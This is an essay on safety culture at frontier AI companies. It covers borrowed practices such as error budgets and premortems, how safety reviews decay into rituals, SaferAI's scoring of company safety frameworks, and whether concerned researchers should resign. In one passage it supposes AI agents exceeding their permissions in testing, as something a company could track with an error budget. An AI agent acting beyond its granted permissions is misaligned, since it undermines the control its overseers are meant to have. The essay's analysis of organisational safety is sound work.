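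AI developers have inherited habits from academic computer science and start-ups, where safety was not a priority. Academic computer scientists value openness and seldom consider the possible consequences of their work, while start-ups try to move fast. Manheim adds that AI companies don't put safety before profit or recruit people who care about safety culture, and that any culture is hard to change once it has formed.

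He proposes that companies look for future risks with formal methods of risk analysis, attack their own systems before release (red-teaming), and submit to audits. Because staff can do all of this regularly, it would partly replace the missing routines. He thinks audits work best in companies that already care, because the others treat them as a formality, but that a bad result could at least make a company's lack of safety public. He also wants real commitment from the industry's leaders. *Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment is organizationally hard* adds that a company's best capabilities researchers, the people who make its models more powerful, need to be convinced as well. That seems right, since junior staff will copy the people whose careers they want.

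The lack of routines may be the easiest of Manheim's obstacles to overcome, because software companies have already built some. Kroll and colleagues point to site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large online services running. Its main tool is an error budget. A service that promises to be available 99.9 per cent of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it uses up those minutes, the team delays new features, and everyone accepts the delay because managers agreed to the limit in advance.

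AI companies could set error budgets for such things as how often an agent exceeds its permissions in testing. But error budgets work partly because an outage costs the company money immediately and happens often enough to count. Neither is true of a catastrophe that has never happened. A budget for small failures would help prevent large ones only if both had similar causes.

### When safety practices become rituals

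Kroll and colleagues doubt that anyone can install a safety culture. They warn against treating culture as an operating system that a company can load onto its staff, a comparison they borrow from the sociologist Susan Silbey. In their account, culture makes some actions acceptable, such as a junior pilot overruling a captain, but people still have to take them. The junior pilot's objection succeeds only if the organisation has decided beforehand to accept a short-term loss when someone raises a serious concern.

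They apply the same reasoning to professional critics. Some high-risk projects appoint people to imagine the worst, and AI companies could do so too. But experiments with devil's advocates find little benefit when the group knows that the dissent is an act. A critic whom managers can ignore may do harm by making a decision look better examined than it was. A consultant told Martelaro and colleagues that some organisations were analysing hazards mainly to placate newer employees. Graduates of a safety course could easily end up in a company like that, using their training to no purpose.

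Practices borrowed from other industries are especially likely to become rituals. A checklist helps a pilot because engineers know in detail how an airliner fails and many crews fly the same model for decades. An AI team may be working with a system that nobody fully understands and that the team will replace in six months. If most items on the team's checklist never catch anything, people will stop thinking about them. Overly strict rules can have a similar effect. *Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment is organizationally hard* mentions a biosafety rule requiring people who get something on their hands to wash them for 15 minutes.

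A team can get used to warnings. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, NASA had seen damage to the rubber seals on earlier flights. Those flights came back safely, so NASA came to treat the damage as acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. An AI company that releases three models with the same unexplained test result and sees no harm may not discuss the result when it appears in a fourth model.

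Practices can still help before the culture is right. After Three Mile Island, nuclear plants had far fewer emergency shutdowns, although nobody could be sure what their operators believed. Kroll and colleagues themselves recommend exercises such as the premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and explains why. This gives people permission to voice doubts they would otherwise keep to themselves. To tell whether a practice has become a ritual, a company could count how often it changes a decision. If a hundred reviews have never delayed a release, the company's systems could be unusually safe, but the reviews could also be a formality.

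### What AI companies have promised

The most detailed comparison of AI companies' commitments is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI. It scored 12 companies' published policies for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria, drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and banking. The median overall score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent.

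Eight of the 12 companies scored 10 per cent or less on risk culture. The chipmaker NVIDIA scored 75 per cent, for promising to build awareness of risk into engineers' daily work, interview engineering teams about early signs of danger and hold regular safety drills. Anthropic and xAI each scored 50 per cent, Anthropic for compulsory training in information security and xAI for stating that it might survey employees about important future developments. Neither the training nor the possible survey is close to a habit of looking for flaws in one's own designs, so even the better scores don't indicate much of a safety mindset.

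Companies varied more in how they protect people who speak up. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 90 per cent. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation and says it won't use contracts to stop former employees from raising safety concerns. Microsoft and xAI scored 75 per cent, and most of the others scored 10 per cent or less. Staff who are allowed to object may still be unable to stop something, and seven companies scored 10 per cent or less on whether they have anyone whose job is to challenge management's decisions about risk.

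Stelling and colleagues stress that they scored companies' documents, not their conduct. A company with careful engineers might have a thin policy, a company with careless ones might have a detailed policy, and a company under little scrutiny can easily promise a lot. The scores are better evidence of what outsiders could hold a company to, though that can also change quickly. In its February 2025 policy, xAI committed to letting outside experts test its safeguards, but it had dropped the commitment by August.

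### Whether worried staff should leave

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, the Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81*. By early October David Robinson had left OpenAI, where he had led the writing of its safety reports, and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

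In response to Robinson, OpenAI said that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to. That September, Anthropic's chief executive had called for the whole industry to slow down. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, but judged current models low-risk. He and Coxon seem to agree that the danger is serious but to disagree about what an employee should do.

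Part of the argument for staying is that resignations can reduce the share of researchers who habitually look for failures. Suppose that 200 of a company's 1,000 researchers have this habit, and 50 of them resign. If a fifth of their replacements have it, the share falls from 20 to 16 per cent. New recruits then have fewer people to learn it from, and managers hear fewer objections. The economist Albert Hirschman observed in 1970 that the people who care most about an organisation's decline are often the first to leave, and that the organisation then loses their criticism. Colleagues may also come to associate concern about safety with quitting.

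In 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024, one of them saying that safety had taken a back seat to products, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. The departures may have resulted from weak support for safety as much as they contributed to it.

Leaving can also enforce a norm, because a norm is weak if nobody will give anything up for it. Kroll and colleagues note that companies compete fiercely for leading AI developers, who do move when they think an employer isn't serious about safety. The public can also learn something from a resignation that a company's own reports may leave out, and a resignation is more believable than a complaint because the person gives up a job. In the hypothetical company, about one in twenty of the researchers without the habit would have to adopt it to offset the loss.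 If many of them are privately worried and think they are alone, a public resignation might persuade that many to do so.

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this put his valuable shares at risk. After journalists reported on these agreements in May 2024, OpenAI said that it would not enforce them and released former employees from them. His departure and refusal helped change a rule about what former employees could say, which affected everyone who left after him. It is much less clear that any resignation has changed how a company trains its models.

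The effect of leaving a company depends largely on where people go. Several OpenAI employees left and started Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic now scores higher than OpenAI on SaferAI's criteria, which suggests that people who leave can build a company with stronger commitments, but it also added another competitor to the race its founders were worried about. An engineer who moves to a more careful rival rewards that rival. Bengio advises leaving the frontier companies altogether, which rewards none of them and would slow them only if enough people left or if those who left were hard to replace.

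It also depends on how much influence the job carries. Resigning gives up a lot if the person can delay a release or their objections regularly change designs, but very little if nobody acts on their reports. In that case, staying may also give the company an unearned reputation for care. This makes Robinson's departure hard to judge from outside. A less demanding successor could make OpenAI's safety reports worse, but if the reports weren't affecting decisions, his public criticism may be more useful than another report would have been.

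As AI systems do more of the research, companies will need fewer researchers, so a threat to resign will probably put less pressure on a company in a few years than it does now. Each remaining supervisor will also have to check far more work, so a resignation is likely to leave a larger gap in the company's checks.
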